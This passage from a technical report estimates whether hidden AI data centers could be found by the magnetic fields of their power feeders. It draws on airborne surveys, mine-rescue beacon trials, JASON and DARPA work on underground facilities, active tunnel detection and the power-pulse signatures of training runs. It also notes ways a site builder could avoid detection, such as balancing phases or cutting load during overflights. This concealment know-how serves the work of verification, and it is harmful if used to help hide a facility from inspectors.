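This setup was very favorable. Because the return wire was so far away, the pair acted almost like a net current of 62 amperes, nearly 30 times the 2.2 amperes assumed for the 50 MW feeder. The drone also stayed within a few meters of the pair. A field trial for detecting hidden data centers would need a drone 20 to 50 meters above a buried cable, an unknown current, and much quieter sensors. The small chips used here have a range of at least ±400 microtesla, which suits a strong field.

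### Airborne geophysical surveys

Aerial surveys for ore and groundwater already collect roughly this kind of data for another purpose. The surveys often use a helicopter to tow a transmitter and a receiver coil 30 to 60 meters above the ground. Power lines interfere with the measurements, so crews commonly record the strength of the 50- or 60-hertz signal in a separate channel to show where the other data are unreliable.

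At a height of 40 meters, the net current of the buried 50 MW feeder would produce a field of about 11 nT, compared with around 660 nT from the overhead line with 500 amperes per phase in the earlier examples. The feeder's signal would be a small peak among many large ones, but it would appear on every flight line that crossed the feeder, and the peaks would lie in a row. If the feeder ran parallel to the flight lines, midway between two that were 200 meters apart, the coil would still pass through a field of about 4 nT.

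These records do not amount to a field trial, because the surveys do not record the load on the lines and the power-line channel is often in relative units, which are enough for users who only want to know which data to ignore. To use the channel as evidence, someone would have to find places where a survey crossed a mapped underground cable and ask the utility how much current the cable was carrying at that hour. This would cost much less than new flights.

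Inspectors could also compare new surveys with old ones. If a row of bumps appeared in a new survey but not in one of the same area from ten years before, someone had probably laid a cable in the meantime or begun sending power through an existing one. The comparison would mean little unless both surveys used similar coils and processing.

### Mine-rescue beacons

The closest tests of detection through deep rock come from mine rescue. After an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in 1968, the US Bureau of Mines developed a beacon that a trapped miner could connect to a loop of wire laid out on the mine floor. Current in the loop produces an alternating magnetic field, and a search party on the surface listens for it with a coil and headphones.

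In 1973, Farstad and colleagues ran trials at sites including Robena No. 4, a deep Pennsylvania coal mine. They ran transmitters at known places underground and had surface crews find the point directly above each one. A horizontal loop produces a purely vertical field at that point, so a coil that senses only horizontal fields picks up no signal there.

| Frequency | Depth | Antenna underground | Error in position | Horizontal range |
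|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,070 Hz | 244 m | Heavy wire around a coal pillar | 5 m | 343 m |
| 2,010 Hz | 221 m | Four portable antennas in series | 8 m | 119 m |
| 3,030 Hz | 221 m | Heavy wire | 15 m | 271 m |
| 1,050 Hz | 302 m | Four portable antennas in series | 2 m | 110 m |
| 2,070 Hz | 302 m | Heavy wire | 5 m | 244 m |
| 2,010 and 3,030 Hz | 244 m | One portable antenna each | Not detected | – |
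| 1,050 Hz | 221 m | One portable antenna | Not detected | – |

The ground at Robena had a resistivity of about 91 Ω·m, which gives a skin depth of 105 meters at 2,070 hertz. The deepest signal at that frequency crossed almost three skin depths of rock. At 60 hertz the same rock has a skin depth of about 620 meters, so a data center in a cavern 302 meters down would be only half a skin depth below the surface. The rock would weaken the data center's 60-hertz field far less than it weakened the signals these crews detected.

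Detection sometimes failed near power lines. The single antennas at 244 meters should have produced about 0.5 and 0.7 pT at the surface, which the crew expected to hear in quiet conditions. But they were listening 60 meters from a three-wire power line and heard neither, although they did hear a stronger transmitter at the same place. At a mine in West Virginia, interference from a power line limited the range in one direction to 40 meters.

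Farstad and colleagues also report that the transmitters in the helicopter test described earlier were 221 meters underground. With the antenna towed below the turbine-powered Bell, the crew heard the signal from an altitude of 38 meters, up to about 150 meters to the side of the source. They lost it at 76 meters. The field should have fallen by only a third to a half between these heights, so even at 38 meters the signal can't have been far above the noise.

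From this they worked out a search plan. Flying at 50 feet per second in lanes 800 feet wide, a crew could cover the whole mine, an area of about four miles by two, in a little over an hour. (The lanes actually add up to some 280,000 feet rather than the 200,000 in their estimate, so an hour and a half is more realistic.)

#### The odds at 1,000 feet

Over the following years the Bureau tested transmitters at 94 coal mines. Durkin (1984), in *Electromagnetic Detection of Trapped Miners*, used the results to predict how often searchers would hear a real beacon. The calculation has three ingredients: the spread of signal strengths at a given depth, the spread of surface noise recorded at 27 of the mines, and the hearing of actual people. For the last, nine listeners sat through 100 trials of 15 seconds at each of three signal-to-noise ratios and rated how sure they were that a signal was present.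 The chance of detection is then

P(detection) = Σ P(R) × P(detection given R)

summed over all signal-to-noise ratios R that can occur at that depth.

The best of the four frequencies, 1,950 hertz, gave a 54% chance of detection from 1,000 feet (305 meters) and 95% from 500 feet, with false alarms in 10% of cases. About 90% of American coal mines were shallower than 1,000 feet, so the chance at a typical mine was better than 54%. Durkin's undated *Assessment Of Present Electromagnetic Techniques For The Location Of Trapped Miners* gives 45% at 1,000 feet. The difference suggests how much such predictions depend on their data and assumptions. A 90% chance at 1,000 feet would require a signal about eight times as strong relative to the noise.

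The measured signals support the calculations about rock. At 630 hertz, doubling the depth weakened the average signal by a factor of 8.6, compared with 8 for a small loop in empty space. At 3,030 hertz the factor was 14. Lower-frequency signals lose less strength in the ground, as the skin-depth formula predicts, and 50 hertz is well below the lowest frequency tested. However, at all depths the 630-hertz signal was three to four times weaker than the formula for empty space gives, which is more than ground losses should cause in the shallower mines. Signals from mines of equal depth also typically differed from the average by a factor of about two in either direction.

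Coal lies in fairly shallow sedimentary rock, but a hidden cavern might be deeper or in another kind of rock. *Electromagnetic Location Systems for Metal/Non Metal Mines* (1979) compared the beacon's capabilities with the depths and conductivities of other kinds of mine and found the beacon inadequate for most. Durkin describes a system for greater depths that transmitted continuously while a computer at the surface added up the signal over time. Its designers aimed for 3,000 feet.

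#### Why a feeder is different

A feeder also transmits continuously, and the equipment in a cavern might be a stronger source than a beacon. The average 630-hertz beacon signal from a depth of 1,000 feet was about 1.3 pT. The seventeen parallel busbar runs in the earlier example would produce up to 0.4 nT at a similar depth, about 300 times as much.

But the beacons' designers could choose their frequencies, and they avoided the grid's. The frequencies in these trials (630, 1,050, 1,950, 2,010, 2,070 and 3,030 hertz) all lie exactly halfway between two harmonics of 60 hertz, so a narrow filter could reject the power lines' signals and keep the beacon's. In one test, two beacons stood 10 meters apart and differed by 60 hertz, and the crew located each without interference from the other. A feeder, however, shares its frequencies with every other line on the grid, so a searcher would hardly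 notice a field of 1.3 pT among theirs.

The shapes of the fields differ too. A beacon is a compact source, so its field falls roughly as 1/r³ and reaches only a small patch of ground. The helicopter therefore had to fly lanes only 800 feet wide, covering about 13 square kilometers an hour. A feeder 10 kilometers long would cross several flight lines even if they were 2 kilometers apart, and at the same speed that spacing covers over 100 square kilometers an hour. A second set of flights at right angles to the first would catch feeders that ran parallel to the original lines, but would halve the rate. Finding the point above a beacon locates the miner, but a searcher who finds a feeder must still trace the cable.

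A trapped miner also wants to be found, so the miner spreads the loop as wide as possible and transmits pulses that the rescuers know how to recognize, and the rescuers have a map of the mine. To avoid detection, the builder of a hidden site would keep the conductors close together, balance the phases and perhaps cut the load while an aircraft is overhead. The 54% is therefore good evidence that weak magnetic signals can cross 300 meters of rock, but it doesn't estimate the chance of finding a data center at that depth.

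### Satellites

Satellites can detect power grids. The French satellite DEMETER, which flew about 700 kilometers up from 2004 to 2010, recorded sharp spectral lines spaced 50 or 100 hertz apart over Europe and 60 or 120 hertz apart over North America. These were mostly harmonics at roughly a kilohertz and above. The Russian satellite Chibis-M later detected signals at the grids' base frequencies of 50 and 60 hertz.

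A single feeder's field is far too weak to detect from a satellite. Suppose the 50 MW feeder is 10 kilometers long and its net current of 2.2 amperes returns at an effective depth of 720 meters. Seen from orbit, this circuit acts as a large loop with a magnetic moment of 2.2 × 10,000 × 720, or about 16 million A·m². At an altitude of 500 kilometers its field is 0.00001 pT, before any loss in the ionosphere, the electrically conducting layer of the upper atmosphere. A satellite travels 500 kilometers in about 66 seconds. Even if the quietest superconducting sensor in the earlier comparison, at 0.01 pT/√Hz, averaged over that time, the remaining noise would be about 100 times the signal. A transmission line 300 kilometers long with a net current of 20 amperes would produce a field some 270 times as strong as the feeder's, and a regional grid has many such lines.

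A better sensor would not help much, because height also blurs the picture. If a pattern of currents on the ground repeats every λ kilometers, its magnetic field at height h has weakened by a factor of

e^(−2πh/λ)

on top of any other losses. The same kind of exponential hides the field of a twisted cable. For detail that repeats every 100 kilometers, seen from 500 kilometers up, the factor is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so neighboring cities merge into one source. A helicopter's coil 40 meters above the ground retains about 8% of a pattern that repeats every 100 meters.

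## Military research on finding underground facilities by their wiring

The Gulf War of 1991 showed that precision-guided bombs could destroy almost any building above ground, and many countries responded by moving weapons plants and command posts underground. The United States then paid for research on finding these sites, including research on detecting the fields from their electrical wiring. None of the published work concerns data centers, but it is relevant because bunkers and hidden data centers both need a power supply and have builders who want to conceal them.

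The most detailed public assessment comes from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, asked JASON for new ways to learn the size, layout and purpose of underground facilities. JASON's report, *Characterization of Underground Facilities* (Happer, Cornwall and colleagues, 1999), rated ten methods. It called monitoring power lines promising at a distance of about 100 meters. That seems to be the distance for measuring a line's current and voltage, since the report gives a much larger one for finding the line. It rated sensing the magnetic fields of a site's machinery as uncertain, although this might work from about a kilometer away, and mapping by electromagnetic induction as not promising.

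Happer and colleagues wanted to map the lines from the air and identify the substations that supply a site. Someone would then attach small sensors to the cables, insulators or towers. The sensors could draw power from the line's field, record the current and report by radio. The study treats secrecy as essential for this step, but an inspector with treaty rights could put a meter in the substation.

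For countries that allow no access, Happer and colleagues suggest watching overhead lines from 100 kilometers away or more. Unbalanced currents might make cables and towers vibrate by 0.01 to 1 millimeter, which radar could perhaps detect. The voltage might be detectable in the radio noise from small electrical discharges around the conductors. They warn that both ideas need considerable work, and burying the line would defeat them.

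### A sensor said to find lines 40 kilometers away

JASON had heard a briefing about airborne sensors for mapping large power grids. According to the briefing, the sensors measured three components of the magnetic field from unbalanced currents, with a noise density of 0.05 pT/√Hz. They could detect power lines up to 40 kilometers away and 100 meters underground, with a resolution of 5 meters on the ground from an altitude of 100 meters. The study does not name the developer or give any currents, ground conditions or test results, so these figures are only claims from a briefing, but the formulas in the earlier sections can be used to check them.

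The claim about depth is the easiest to accept. If the 50 MW feeder were buried 100 meters deep and the aircraft flew 100 meters above the ground, the balanced currents would produce a field of 0.14 nT at the sensor, which is 2,700 times the sensor's noise after one second of averaging. A 1% net current would produce 2.2 nT, or 44,000 times the noise.

At 40 kilometers, the return current in the ground cancels most of the field. Over ground of 100 Ω·m, roughly 0.1 pT remains for each ampere of net current. The overhead line from the earlier examples, with 20 amperes of net current, would produce about 2 pT, or 40 times the sensor's one-second noise. Its balanced currents of 500 amperes per phase would produce about 0.03 pT. The claim is therefore possible for a long line with a large net current, which fits the statement that the sensors detected unbalanced currents.

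The sensor's claimed range is much less plausible for the feeder of a hidden site. The 50 MW feeder's 2.2 amperes would produce about 0.2 pT if the cable ran straight for a few hundred kilometers, but a 10-kilometer feeder would produce only about a quarter of that, which is no more than the sensor's noise after one second of averaging. The searcher could average for longer, but other power lines would still interfere. A circle with a radius of 40 kilometers covers 5,000 square kilometers, and an overhead line produces about twenty times as strong a field at 10 kilometers as at 40. In any inhabited region, the fields of the nearest lines would hide those of distant ones. The sensor might reach its claimed range in a desert with a single transmission line.

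The 5-meter resolution is reasonable if it means how accurately the sensor locates a single cable. At a height of 100 meters, a 5-meter sideways shift of the cable changes the horizontal field on the side of the peak by about 3% of the maximum. The sensor could easily measure that change if the crew knew the aircraft's position accurately enough.

As a distance at which the sensor can separate two cables, 5 meters is hardly possible. If two cables 5 meters apart carry equal net currents in step, their combined peak is only 0.06% lower than that of a single cable with the same total current. A single cable a few centimeters deeper would look almost the same. Two distinct peaks in the horizontal field appear only when the distance between the cables is more than

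s = 2h / √3

where h is the sensor's height above them. For h = 100 meters this is 115 meters. An inspector could use such a sensor to find a corridor of cables but not to count the cables in it.

The quoted noise of 0.05 pT/√Hz is also hard to believe for a sensor in flight, because vibration rotates the sensor in the Earth's field and produces a false signal. Keeping that signal below 0.05 pT would require the tip of a one-meter boom to move by no more than a nanometer at the grid frequency. Combining the three measured components into a total field would relax this limit about a thousandfold, to a micrometer. The quoted figure most likely describes the sensor at rest.

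### Magnetic fields from machinery in the cavern

Happer and colleagues also considered sensing the facility itself. They saw little hope in looking for distortions of the Earth's steady magnetic field, because geology produces similar distortions. They were more interested in the alternating fields that leak from motors and other electrical machinery at 10 to 1,000 hertz. In 1989, SRI International, a California research institute, had studied detecting tunnels by low-frequency magnetic emissions, but its results are hard to find publicly.

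At a distance, a machine's stray field falls as 1/r³, like the transformer's in the earlier calculation. A machine with a magnetic moment of 1 A·m² produces 0.0001 pT at 1 kilometer. Happer and colleagues thought commercial induction coils could detect this field after about 100 seconds of averaging. The coils would need a noise density of 0.001 pT/√Hz, one fiftieth that of the airborne sensor in the same study.

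They considered natural noise a more serious limit than the coils. Near the grid frequency, this noise is usually below 1 pT/√Hz, which leaves up to 0.1 pT after 100 seconds of averaging. To match that at 1 kilometer, a source would need a moment of about 1,000 A·m². A large data center's equipment might easily exceed this. If the seventeen busbar runs in the earlier example were all parallel, they would produce 5 to 10 pT at the same distance, before any loss in the ground.

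Other power lines would still hide this signal. The overhead line with 20 amperes of net current produces about 500 pT at 3 kilometers, at least fifty times as much as the busbars at 1 kilometer. The study's section on machinery mentions power lines only as spikes in the noise spectrum. It also assumes that the ground hardly weakens the machinery's field, because the skin depth is much larger than any realistic depth or range. This assumption is too optimistic near the top of the frequency range, since the skin depth in average ground is only 160 meters at 1,000 hertz.

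The study suggests two ways to reduce natural noise. One is to measure only the vertical component of the field, because noise that travels between the ground and the ionosphere should be mostly horizontal. This should also reduce noise from distant power lines, since a line 10 kilometers away over average ground produces a vertical field only about a tenth as strong as its horizontal one. It would not help against a line a few hundred meters away, whose vertical field is stronger than its horizontal one.

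The other suggestion is to look for rotating fields, which electrical machines often produce and lightning probably doesn't. Three cables in a triangle also produce a rotating field, so the idea could apply to a feeder. However, the field that remains at a distance is usually that of the net current, which doesn't rotate.

Nobody could tell JASON how strong the fields of real facilities were, which probably explains the "uncertain" rating. Happer and colleagues advised DARPA to start by measuring the fields around ordinary commercial machinery and cataloging the results. They also recommended research on mapping feeder networks, which they thought would help both find and characterize underground facilities.

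### DARPA's sensors on the ground and in the air

By 2004, DARPA had a program for both purposes. In *Counter Underground Facilities*, a talk to potential contractors, Duckworth describes a prototype network of ground sensors that listened for sound, vibrations and electromagnetic fields from underground sites. Duckworth says DARPA's studies had proven that these signals could reveal a facility's function and level of activity, but gives no distances or field strengths to support this.

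A crew placed the sensors by hand, and DARPA planned to demonstrate them later that year at two stand-ins for real facilities. Duckworth reported that environmental clutter, rather than sensor noise or wind, limited the performance of the acoustic, seismic and electromagnetic sensors. Because this finding covers all three types, it isn't a measurement of clutter from power lines, but it agrees with the calculations above, in which other lines hide a feeder long before sensor noise does.

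According to the slides from Duckworth's talk, the network's software processed signals near 60 hertz by using a magnetic reference sensor to derive two waves a quarter of a cycle apart. It then used these waves to estimate the strength and phase of a signal in the other sensors' output. Someone searching for a feeder could make the same comparison with a reference signal from a wall socket.

The next step was the Low-Altitude Airborne Sensor System (LAASS), a set of sensors for a small unmanned aircraft. It was meant to find unknown facilities soon after troops entered hostile territory and to produce an image of the facilities' layout. Aviation Week's *DARPA seeking sensors to detect hidden facilities* describes it as meant to detect power infrastructure as well as underground or hidden facilities, in both the countryside and cities. No other public program seems to have come as close to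 searching for hidden power feeds.

Test flights were due to begin a month after the talk. A crewed aircraft would fly at several altitudes over underground facilities in the mountains, and over a controlled urban area with its power in various configurations. It would tow a quiet pod containing magnetometers for both the total field and its separate components, along with electric, acoustic and vibration sensors. Instruments and generators at the sites would provide a record of what was running. The test was well designed because this record, which surveys for ore and groundwater lack, let the researchers compare the field in the air with known loads on the ground.

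DARPA expected noise from the aircraft to be the first problem. The slides list the usual remedies, such as vibration-absorbing mounts, a suitable aircraft, and electronics that subtract the noise picked up by reference sensors. Duckworth hoped for sensors quiet enough to search wide areas quickly, even in cluttered cities.

The second difficulty was inferring a facility's wiring from its magnetic field. The software would have to find a set of conductors and currents that reproduced the field along the flight paths. The Southampton group had the same task with a single cable under a road, but the wiring in an underground facility was, in Duckworth's words, "a hairy mess of equipment and tangled runs and drops." A simple model of it might put the center of the tunnel in the wrong place. In the drone tests by Vasiljević and colleagues, one missing return wire shifted the calculated position.

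Distance makes this worse because the fine detail disappears first, as it does with satellites. From 100 meters away, an aircraft might find the center of the wiring and its general direction, but could hardly make out the rooms. A feeder is much easier to model than a facility because, over a straight stretch, it takes only the cable's position, direction and depth, and the strength of its balanced and net currents.

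If the test flights succeeded, DARPA planned to invite proposals for a complete system six to eight months later. Aviation Week reported such a call for proposals, which suggests that DARPA was satisfied with the flights. But no results from the flights, or from any later aircraft, appear to be public. The system may have disappointed its sponsors or worked well enough for them to keep it secret.

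### Finding a cavity, or the metal in it

All of these sensors work only on facilities that are using electricity. The military also worked on active detection, which can find a site that has switched everything off. Defense Industry Daily's *BAE's Bunker Finder* reports that in one program, ATAEM, the defense company BAE Systems received an $8.2 million contract for a proof-of-concept system to find underground facilities from the air.

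The induction mapping that JASON rated as not promising is meant to detect the cavity itself. A transmitter sends out a low-frequency wave, and detectors on the surface pick up places where the ground conducts differently. Happer and colleagues cite a rule from the oil and mineral industry that this works to a depth of about three times the cavity's diameter, if the depth is no more than a few skin depths. A hall 10 meters across would thus be detectable down to about 30 meters. Advanced Power Technologies, a company working for the US Air Force, believed it could improve on this by a factor of two or three.

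Happer and colleagues saw two of the company's tests. The company had located an abandoned mining tunnel in Alaska, 2.5 meters across and 25 meters deep, with almost no error in depth. The rock there was very uniform. In Texas, it had searched for a 5-meter tunnel 55 to 60 meters down, near a boundary between chalk and shale. A first attempt gave the depth rather precisely, but the early results of a later one were less encouraging.

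The study's objections to the method are mostly practical. The detectors stood only 4 meters apart and would have to cover the whole area above a suspected site, requiring more than 60,000 positions per square kilometer. Groundwater interfered with detection, and a builder could defeat the method by laying chicken wire at or just below the surface.

Metal inside the cavity makes the search easier. Mines and tunnels usually contain power cables, pipes or rails, and a radio wave induces a current in them. This current produces a second, weak magnetic field that spreads from the conductor to the surface.

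The technique grew out of the search for North Korean tunnels under the demilitarized zone. Hundreds of people searched, and they found four tunnels between 1974 and 1990. Happer and colleagues attribute these discoveries mainly to defectors, North Korean mistakes and luck, and report that defectors claimed there were about a dozen tunnels. Such tunnels need very little power, so a passive magnetic search would have had almost nothing to detect.

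Stolarczyk (2000), in *Detection and Imaging of Underground Structures by Exploiting ELF/VLF Radiowaves*, gives a formula for the current in a long, thin conductor. Without its phase, it is

I = E / (μ0 f |ln(ka)|)

where E is the electric field along the conductor, f the frequency and a the conductor's radius. The wave number k is about 1.4 divided by the skin depth. For the same electric field, a lower frequency induces a larger current, and it also reaches deeper into the ground.

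The induced currents can be very small. Stolarczyk suggests using existing transmitters, such as the US Navy's low-frequency station in Washington state, whose signal had a vertical electric field of 2.6 millivolts per meter at the Nevada Test Site. At 20 kilohertz in average ground, the horizontal field is only about 1% as strong as the vertical one. By the formula above, it would induce roughly 0.1 milliamperes in a long cable near the surface. The net current assumed for the 50 MW feeder is nearly 20,000 times as large, so active detection doesn't produce a stronger signal than a loaded feeder already does. Its advantage is that the searcher can choose a frequency different from the grid's.

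The original wave is much stronger than the field it induces, so the receiver has to suppress the original wave. Stolarczyk used a gradiometer with two coils about 3 meters apart, wired in opposition so that a distant transmitter's signal nearly cancels.

When a crew walks across a tunnel with this instrument, the signal rises to a peak, drops to a minimum directly above the conductor, and rises to a second peak. The distance between the peaks gives the depth. For a single conductor at depth d, the horizontal field is proportional to d/(x² + d²), and it changes most steeply at x = d/√3 on either side. The depth is then

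d = (√3 / 2) × S

where S is the distance between the peaks.

### Tests of active detection

The US Army compared several techniques in 1993 at a smuggling tunnel under the Mexican border at Otay Mesa, California. Ground-penetrating radar failed to detect the tunnel, but the active gradiometer detected it clearly. The strongest signal came from the tunnel's conductors.

Stolarczyk later tested an improved gradiometer at Otay Mesa and other sites. *Detection of Underground Tunnels with a Synchronized Electromagnetic Wave Gradiometer* (Stolarczyk, Troublefield and Battis, 2005) added tests at a railroad tunnel and a training mine. *An Electromagnetic Induction Method for Underground Target Detection and Characterization* (Bartel and Cress, 1997) describes earlier work with a similar instrument at the Nevada Test Site. The table combines their results.

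| Site | Frequency | Actual depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling tunnel, Otay Mesa | – | 10–16 m | Estimated depths of 12–20 m |
| Railroad tunnel, New Mexico | 20 kHz | 21 m | Estimated depth of 24 m |
| Delta Mine, Alaska | 2 and 20 kHz | 30 m | Estimated depth of 26 m |
| Cloud Chamber, Nevada | 30 kHz | 5 m | Detected |
| Yucca Mountain Tunnel, Nevada | 5 kHz | 30 m | Detected |

The searchers knew about all of these structures in advance. Most of the estimated depths were within a few meters of the true ones, accurate enough to guide a drill. The largest error at Otay Mesa was 17 feet (5 meters). Stolarczyk and colleagues describe the test environments as relatively benign.

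The closest thing to a real search also took place at Otay Mesa, where informants had told the Border Patrol about further tunnels. A survey between the two border fences picked up a signal that suggested a conductor 15 to 18 meters down. Drilling did not hit a tunnel but brought up traces of cement. Stolarczyk thought the smugglers might have filled the tunnel in, but the signal may have come from something else.

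The railroad survey seems to have also detected a second tunnel, about 12 meters from the first, which contained neither rails nor cables. Stolarczyk and colleagues explain that water collects on tunnel floors and carries dissolved salts into the rock, which can make the floor at least three times as conductive as it was before. *Electromagnetic geophysical tunnel detection experiments*, by Wayland, Lee and colleagues, reports that tunnels with no metal and tunnels with only a thin wire were also detected at a mine in Arizona. Those experiments had the advantage of a source in a borehole as well as on the surface.

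#### Other conductors

Choosing a frequency that the grid doesn't use avoids other power lines' own signals, but the radio wave still induces currents in those lines, just as it does in a tunnel's cables.

At the US Army's Permafrost Tunnel near Fairbanks, Alaska, a power cable on the surface close to the line of the tunnel interfered with gradiometer measurements. On one crossing, the gradiometer showed a minimum above the tunnel but a stronger response from the cable 3 meters away. On another, the cable dominated the whole signal.

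An overhead line can produce a signal like that of a buried one. In New Mexico, Stolarczyk tested the gradiometer under two power conductors 25 and 29 feet above the ground. The signal had two peaks nearly 30 feet apart, much as it would for a cable buried at a similar distance below the surface. A crew on foot can see an overhead line and allow for it, but they can't see a buried pipe or an unmapped cable.

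#### Depth and access

All the conductors in these tests were within about 30 meters of the surface. At 10 kilohertz the skin depth in average ground is 50 meters, so a cavern 300 meters down is six skin depths deep. Absorption of the wave on the way down and the induced field on the way back up would weaken the signal by a factor of more than 100,000, in addition to the losses from distance. In wet granite porphyry, the skin depth at 10 kilohertz is about 340 meters, and absorption would leave a sixth of the signal after both trips.

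With a distant transmitter, the induced field may be close to the level of natural noise. Stolarczyk's project prepared to use HAARP, an Air Force-backed transmitter in Alaska that makes natural currents in the upper atmosphere radiate at low frequencies. Stolarczyk expected the original wave to have a field of about 1 pT on the ground, 50 times the natural noise in a band 1 hertz wide. Stolarczyk and colleagues put the induced field at a tenth to a hundredth of that, which would make it between five times the noise and half of it. Longer averaging would help. The tests in the table used transmitters on or near the site, but JASON heard of one success with a signal from the upper atmosphere, at a mine tunnel in Alaska.

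A searcher with access to the site's wiring can do much better. At the Permafrost Tunnel and the nearby Silver Fox Mine, the crew held the transmitting loop against the power cables at the entrance. The signal spread through the underground wiring, and the crew followed it from the surface. Stolarczyk cites calculations that a 50-kilohertz signal loses less than 1 decibel (about 11% of its strength) per kilometer along conductors in a tunnel. The grounding wires carry the signal past open switches, though transformers weaken it.

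If an inspector applied a signal to a suspicious feeder from the grid end, as a cable locator does in active mode, the signal might likewise spread into the cavern and reveal the layout of its wiring. Signal losses along a buried cable would differ from those in a tunnel, so the range would need testing.

Without such a starting point, active detection suits only small areas. Bartel and Cress limited it to searches of a few square kilometers, where searchers can get within a few hundred feet of the suspected site on the ground. They thought it would probably have to be done openly, and gave the United Nations inspections in Iraq as an example.

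## Telling a compute site from other large loads

A searcher who has followed a loaded feeder to its end still doesn't know whether it supplies a data center, a mine, a paper mill or a hospital. From outside, the searcher can measure how the current changes over months, over seconds and within a single cycle. Some of these changes are typical of computing, though few are unique to it.

### Steady load

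Most commercial buildings use far more power by day than at night. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the load of a training run as a steep climb followed by a long stretch of nearly constant high demand. A hidden training cluster should therefore draw about the same current at three in the morning as at noon, for weeks. The load from inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, partly follows the users' day.

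A flat load remains detectable at a distance because detecting it requires measuring only the strength of the main 50 or 60 hertz field. In a remote area, a sensor 100 meters from the 50 MW feeder could track the feeder's 0.5 to 5 nT field for as long as the sensor has power. This is much harder near a town, because the fields of other lines rise and fall over the day and a flat load adds only a constant to them.

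Many cryptocurrency mines and factories share this steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The largest reach 500 MW. They use an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, chip factories and large university campuses also draw steady loads of this size.

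A month of flat current would rule out a shopping mall but not a cryptocurrency mine. Many mines switch off when electricity gets expensive, which someone training a model would rather not do. But an operator who wanted to pass for a miner could pause training during those hours.

### Harmonics

A basic three-phase rectifier, the kind at the front of many motor drives, draws its current in six pulses per cycle. In the ideal case, its fifth harmonic is a fifth as strong as its main current, its seventh is a seventh as strong, and the 11th and 13th follow the same pattern.

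Server power supplies distort the current much less. Cheerla (2026) explains in *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* that their power-factor correction circuits make the current follow the voltage. Cooling equipment increasingly runs on variable-speed drives, so a good part of a data center's fifth harmonic may come from its pumps and fans, which factories also have. Cryptocurrency mines have power supplies similar to those of servers.

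The harmonics are also weak at a distance. If a tenth of the 50 MW site's power goes through basic drives, the fifth harmonic is about 2% of the feeder's current. With balanced phases, it produces 11 pT at 100 meters. The overhead line from the earlier examples, 1 kilometer away and with a fifth harmonic of only 1%, produces about 11 pT from its balanced currents and 35 pT from its net current. A searcher would need to put a sensor beside the cable or work far from other lines to use harmonics.

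### The pulse of a training run

The power draw of a large training run also pulses because its chips calculate and exchange results in step. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) contrasts these rapid, structured swings with the smooth load of a steady industrial plant. Cryptocurrency mining machines work independently, so their small fluctuations mostly average out. The pulse is therefore the best candidate for telling a training cluster from a cryptocurrency mine.

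In most descriptions, power falls while the chips exchange data. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts the calculating phase at 55 to 80% of each cycle. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) instead describes a brief spike in power as the network between the chips fills up. The difference matters little for detection because the current repeats at the same rate in both cases.

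The published measurements say more about the frequency of the swings than about their size:

- In roughly a year of recordings, the Virginia utility Dominion found a load cycling at about 0.40 hertz, Cheerla reports. Its engineers had first mistaken the cycling for an unstable grid. Cheerla gives no size in megawatts.
- Grid monitoring reports link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 hertz, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*.
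- *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds, with most of their energy between 0.2 and 3 hertz.

That last paper calculates the size of the power swing. An H100 draws 700 watts when busy and about 100 when idle. With power supplies that are 90% efficient, the difference is 667 watts on the grid side, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 chips. If the chips are busy for 80% of each cycle, the main component of the resulting square wave has an amplitude of 24.9 MW. The calculation assumes all the chips drop to idle together. Kimpson and colleagues' simulations use a drop of only about 30%, which would make the main component a third to a half as large.

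*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) mentions faster fluctuations, of 5 to 30 hertz, within the calculating phase. Power supplies dampen the fastest changes. Cheerla notes that a chip can change its power draw within microseconds, but a whole facility's load takes roughly 50 milliseconds to ramp.

Some industrial machines also draw power in pulses, so a pulsing load does not prove that a site is computing. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) reports that a director at Texas RE, which oversees the reliability of the Texas grid, compared the load profiles of AI data centers to those of steel mills. But the power draw of a steel mill's arc furnace fluctuates erratically, while that of a training run repeats at a rate that drifts slowly. A large piston compressor would be easier to confuse with training because it loads its motor rhythmically,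 often a few times a second.

### Sidebands of the grid frequency

When the load swings, the strength of the 50 or 60 hertz current swings with it. Engineers call this amplitude modulation, and AM radio works the same way. If the grid frequency is f, the swing frequency s, and the swing a fraction m of the average current I₀, the current is

I(t) = I₀ [1 + m cos(2πst)] cos(2πft)

which is the same as

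I(t) = I₀ cos(2πft) + (m I₀ / 2) [cos(2π(f + s)t) + cos(2π(f − s)t)]

So the swing adds two weaker currents, called sidebands, at f + s and f − s. Each has half of the fraction m.

At about 18 MW per 10,000 actual H100s, the 50 MW site could run about 28,000 of them. The calculation above gives each chip a main component of 249 watts, which adds up to 7 MW, or 14% of the site's load. If the chips go through one cycle per second on a 50 hertz grid, the sidebands are at 49 and 51 hertz, and each carries 7% of the feeder's 219 amperes, or about 15 amperes.

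At 100 meters, the balanced currents produce sidebands of 38 pT each. A net current of 1% would add 310 pT if it rises and falls with the load. A real run's cycles are irregular, so the searcher can't just average for hours at exactly 51 hertz. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that this irregularity spreads the line over about 0.06 hertz, and the line also drifts. Their detection program cuts the recording into 16-second pieces and looks for the strongest signal whose frequency changes only slowly from piece to piece. Over 16 seconds, Su and colleagues' optically pumped sensor has a noise of about 6 pT, so even the balanced part of the signal is more than six times the noise.

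The sensor has to measure the strength of the grid-frequency field often enough to catch its pulses. Kimpson and colleagues found that a power meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second would erase a pulse that repeats every second. The sensor also has to stay still. An aircraft crosses the strong part of the field in about three seconds, too little time to reliably tell 49 hertz from 50, and the field's rise and fall during the crossing creates its own sidebands.

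Other power lines interfere less with the sidebands than with the main field, because most of their field is at exactly 50 hertz. If the swing shifted the local voltage by 0.1% and the currents on neighbouring lines changed with it, the sidebands of the overhead line at 1 kilometer would be only about 2 pT.

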